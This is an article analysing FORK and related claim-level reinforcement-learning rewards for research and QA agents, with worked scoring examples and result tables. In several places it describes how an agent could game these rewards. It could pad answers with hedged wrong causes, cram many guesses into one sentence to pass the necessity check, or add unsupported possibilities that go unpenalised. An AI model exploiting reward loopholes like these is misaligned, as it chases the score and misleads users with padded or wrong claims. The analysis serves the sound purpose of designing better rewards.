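If $K_j$ units support criterion $j$, each of them receives $1/K_j$ from it. The credit of unit $i$ is the sum over all the criteria that it supports:

$$c_i=\sum_{j\,:\,i\text{ supports }j}\frac{1}{K_j}$$

The engineer's checklist gives 4 points for the expired certificate, 3 for the lack of database connections, 2 for the unlimited retries and 1 for the length of the outage. Here is how FORK might score a report with five units, two of which are hedged but wrong causes.

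| Unit | Criteria supported | Credit | Necessary | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expired certificate took the service down for three hours. | certificate (half), length (all) | 1.5 | yes | yes |
| The log shows failed connections from the minute the certificate expired. | certificate (half) | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| The service had also run out of database connections. | connections (all) | 1.0 | yes | yes |
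| A full disk may have contributed. | none | 0 | no | no |
| A cyberattack may also have played a part. | none | 0 | no | no |

The report meets criteria worth 8 of the 10 points, so its recall is 0.80. With the threshold at 0.50, three of the five units are necessary and correct, and precision is 0.60. With beta equal to 1, the reward is

$$\frac{2\times 0.60\times 0.80}{0.60+0.80}=0.69$$

Without the two hedged causes, precision would be 1.00 and the reward 0.89. The coverage reward would be 0.80 in both cases.

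At a threshold of 0.75, the sentence about the log would also count as unnecessary, and the reward for the five units would fall to 0.53. When several sentences of evidence support one cause, they share its credit, so a high threshold could penalize good evidence. The grader's instructions allow for this by having it choose a lower threshold when a question needs a list or a set of steps. The credits also don't depend on the weights of the criteria, so the sentence about database connections would be just as necessary if that criterion were worth only 1 point.

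FORK changes when a guess is worth adding. Suppose the agent has written the three good sentences and is considering "unlimited retries may have made it worse". If the guess matches the checklist, and the grader accepts the hedge as correct, the reward rises from 0.89 to 1.00. If the guess is wrong, the reward falls to 0.77. The guess therefore pays only if it has a better than 51 percent chance of being right, whereas the coverage reward favours adding it at any probability above zero. (The exact cutoff varies from report to report, as it does for F-measures in general.)

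Both wrong causes fail on necessity before their truth is checked, because a unit that earns no credit can never be necessary. A claim checker that reads "may have" as a statement about a possibility would pass them both. FORK's truth check is also strict about hedges. Under its instructions, a hedge "still asserts that the link or effect is real", so it doesn't lower the standard of proof.

### Medical and science results

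FORK roughly doubled precision and lowered recall by about 3 points compared with plain coverage. The table also includes two simpler rewards that Ryu and colleagues tried. In one, the grader compared each whole answer with the base model's and rewarded a win. In the other, the grader decided whether each unit was necessary without using credits.

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Length in characters | Win rate | Win rate on HealthBench |
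|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Preference for the whole answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| F1 with direct judgements of necessity | 33.8% | 47.7% | 4,312 | 44.0% | 63.4% |
| FORK, beta = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

(The abstract of the paper gives the rise in win rate as 10.6 to 68.0 percent, but the 10.6 belongs to OnlineRubrics.)

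The whole-answer preference achieved nearly the same win rate as FORK without checking individual claims. This is unsurprising, since it trains the model on something very close to the win rate. FORK's clearest advantage is in recall, which was 32.5 percent compared with 27.5 percent for the whole-answer preference.

GPT-5.4 also rated the answers from 1 to 7. On factual correctness, the base model scored 4.90, the model trained for coverage scored 3.77, and the model trained with FORK scored 4.81. FORK therefore avoided most of the drop caused by coverage training, but it didn't make the answers more accurate than the base model's. The FORK answers were rated more complete than the base model's, at 5.73 compared with 4.83, and were about 45 percent longer.

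The same comparison on science questions used a beta of 1.25. The last two columns are for ResearchQA, whose questions weren't part of the training.

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Length in characters | Win rate | ResearchQA recall | ResearchQA win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 31.4% | 33.5% | 4,453 | 38.6% | 64.4% | 16.1% |
| Coverage with general criteria | 31.8% | 37.9% | 4,128 | 42.5% | 62.1% | 26.6% |
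| FORK, beta = 1.25 | 30.4% | 45.1% | 3,038 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 67.1% |

Recall on ResearchQA was 5.5 points lower with FORK than with plain coverage, a noticeable loss on a test that measures almost nothing but recall.

Some of the improvement in precision has little to do with guessing. On a question about coughs and allergies, the coverage-trained model ended its answer with "Stay well!" and then started answering again, more than once. An average of 9,195 characters is probably close to the 2,000-token limit that Ryu and colleagues set. FORK removes repetition like this as well as wrong claims. A physics example better illustrates the problem of unnecessary wrong claims. The coverage-trained model correctly calculated the work done by a force, then added a check based on the false claim that the force was conservative. The FORK-trained model stopped after the correct answer.

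### Why the way of combining the scores matters

Averaging precision and recall is simpler than using an F-measure, but it lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. A cautious report with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.20 averages 0.60, more than a report with 0.50 on both. F1 reverses the order, giving the cautious report 0.33 and the other 0.50. Ryu and colleagues tested averaging and F-measures with three values of beta on the medical questions.

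| Combination | Recall | Precision | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 26.2% | 55.3% | 32.8% |
| F-beta, beta = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 37.5% |
| F-beta, beta = 1.25 | 35.8% | 49.0% | 38.6% |
| F-beta, beta = 2 | 35.5% | 43.6% | 36.7% |

As expected, averaging gave slightly higher precision and much lower recall. With a beta of 1.25, recall rose to match that of the coverage reward, while precision was still nearly twice as high. The answers were also less than half as long as those from coverage training.

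Raising beta to 2 lowered precision without increasing recall, although 2 had worked best when Chen and colleagues trained models to select passages. Ryu and colleagues don't settle which value is best.

### Where FORK could go wrong

FORK uses the checklist to decide which claims are necessary, so it treats a useful point that the checklist omits as needless. Suppose a faulty backup also contributed to the outage, but the checklist omits it. An agent that adds this true cause to the three good sentences lowers its precision from 1.00 to 0.75 and its reward from 0.89 to 0.77, the same drop as for adding a wrong claim. This matters most for research agents, because people often use them to find things the checklist's author didn't know.

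Scoring whole sentences also leaves a loophole. An agent could put all ten causes into one sentence beginning "The outage may have come from". That sentence supports three criteria, so it is necessary. If it passes the truth check, precision is 1/1, recall is 0.90 and the reward is 0.95, higher than the 0.89 for the three good sentences. If it fails, the reward is zero. The reward then depends on the truth check, which is supposed to fail a sentence if any part of it is wrong. Splitting the sentence into ten claims would be safer.

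That truth check relies on what the grader already knows and what the question states. This is reasonable for common medical knowledge, but a grader without the shop's logs can't tell whether a disk was full on a particular night. If it follows its instructions, it should mark even the true cause as uncertain. A research agent would need a version of FORK whose grader can see the evidence.

The grader is also fairly weak at judging necessity. Ryu and colleagues compared possible graders with the majority view of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on 40 answers. The grader they chose correlated with the majority at 0.534 on necessity, compared with 0.703 on factual correctness. To work around this, they designed the credits so that the grader matches units to criteria and chooses a threshold instead of judging necessity directly. Its correlation on the threshold was 0.760, but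 they don't report one for the matching.

To test the credits, the researchers removed sentences from 40 answers, starting with those FORK marked as unnecessary. Recall hardly changed until 40 percent of the sentences were gone. When they used direct judgements to choose the sentences instead, recall fell steadily. This evidence is weaker than it looks because FORK chooses sentences using the same checklist that is used to measure recall. A useful sentence that matched no criterion on the checklist could be removed without lowering recall.

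The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. The main results use instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues, which favour a short accurate answer over a long list with errors. With instructions from Rezaei and colleagues, FORK with a beta of 1 won 84.8 percent of the medical comparisons, and the version with direct judgements of necessity won 84.6 percent. Both rewards still easily beat the base model, but the gap between them shrank from 24 points to 0.2, so the case for measuring precision is stronger than the case for measuring it with credits.

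The trained model had seven billion parameters and answered without searching. Nobody counted its hedges, and we don't know whether FORK would reduce hedged lists in a stronger agent that reads sources.

### Other rewards for individual claims

Li and colleagues, in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, combine a checklist with a truth score for every claim. To make the checklist, they have the base model answer each question eight times and keep the important claims that Wikipedia supports. The grader then labels each item on the checklist as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. This gives three rewards:

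- Recall is the share of all the items that are consistent.
- Checklist precision is the share of consistent items among those that the answer either confirms or contradicts.
- Truthfulness is the average score that a small model gives to all the claims in the answer, including those that the checklist doesn't cover.

A hedged list of ten causes, three of them right, could get full marks for recall and checklist precision. The seven wrong causes are absent from the checklist, so they count as neither consistent nor contradictory, and only the truthfulness reward can penalize them. With the paper's best weights, a quarter each for recall and checklist precision and a half for truthfulness, a report with two true causes would get 0.92. The ten-cause report would get 0.65 if the small model scored the wrong causes as false, but 1.00 if it accepted claims worded with "may have" as true. These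 figures leave out smaller rewards for length, format and general quality. FORK would still penalize the wrong causes in the second case if each had its own sentence, because it also requires every unit to be necessary.

Tests on LongWiki, a set of long-answer questions based on Wikipedia, show the separate effects of the rewards. Recall here is measured up to 32 supported claims.

| Training reward | Recall | Precision |
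|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.661 | 0.435 |
| Checklist rewards only | 0.678 | 0.424 |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 |
| All three | 0.681 | 0.552 |

Training on truthfulness alone nearly halved recall. Training with all three rewards raised both measures above the base model's. These models, like the one trained with FORK, answered from memory.

Two other claim-level rewards avoid some of FORK's difficulties, as Ryu and colleagues describe them. Jhaveri and colleagues (2025) train models to write clinical notes from conversations, using an F1 score over claims. The grader checks both precision and recall against the conversation, so it doesn't need to know what is true in the outside world. Gao and colleagues (2026) train models to describe videos. Details that are visible in the video but missing from the reference description earn reduced credit, and they can add only a limited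 amount to recall. A similar rule for research reports would give the agent some credit for finding the faulty backup, while limiting the credit it could collect for true but minor details.

### Rewards for agents that browse

A research agent has an advantage over a model that answers from memory, because the grader can check its claims against the pages it cites. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, use this to make credit harder to earn. They train agents on questions that involve several unnamed people, places or things, and break each question into single facts. An agent gets credit for a fact only if all of these are true:

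- The final response names everything that the fact refers to.
- The cited pages fully support the fact.
- A chain of other supported facts connects it to the agent's answer.

The last condition prevents an agent from earning credit for something that fits one clue but has nothing to do with its answer. The agent also gets credit for these facts only when its final answer is correct. The correct answer is worth 70 percent of the reward, and the facts are worth up to 30 percent. On BrowseComp, a difficult test of web search, the larger agent scored 24.8 percent when trained with this reward and 18.9 percent when trained with a reward for correct answers alone. Both versions could use a long context.

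Under the rule, a guess such as "it may have been an expired certificate" would get no credit without a supporting page. But the formula doesn't subtract anything for unsupported claims, so an agent that had already found the answer could add seven unsupported possibilities without losing credit, unless the response became too long. Zhang and colleagues do guard against one form of padding by checking at most 20 cited pages, so that an agent can't gain by citing hundreds.

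*DEEPRUBRIC* trains an agent to write full reports, basing half of the reward on the checklist and a fifth on how well the cited sources support each claim. During reinforcement learning, the agent's citation precision on a test of scientific questions rose from 83.9 to 91.5 percent, and its citation recall from 61.4 to 72.2 percent. An uncited guess could lower the citation part of the reward, but a strong checklist score could make up for it because the two parts are added together.

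*Thomson* (2026) may come closest to a full claim-level reward for research agents. It trains models on research questions and checklists written by subject experts. A language model extracts the claims from whole paragraphs, and separate rewards for qualities such as relevance and factuality use that list. The factuality reward compares each claim with an evidence source and with the other claims, then averages the results. A hedged guess without evidence would lower that average if the extractor treats it as a claim and the checker doesn't accept it merely as a possibility.

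Checking every claim during training can be expensive. The most accurate checker that Huang and colleagues tested with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim. If an agent wrote 16 reports for each question, with 100 claims in each report, checking them would cost about $1,860 per question, or nearly $17 million for the roughly 9,000 questions that Shao and colleagues used. Checking related claims together would reduce the total to about $3 million but would be less accurate. Li and colleagues avoid searching during training by preparing their checklist and truthfulness model in advance. Their reward took 2.0 seconds per answer to compute, compared with 10.6 seconds for FActScore.

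FORK's necessity test also needs no search, since it uses only the report and the checklist. A developer could apply it to every report and check the evidence only for the units that pass. In the five-unit report, the developer would check three sentences instead of five, and the two wrong causes would already have lowered the reward.
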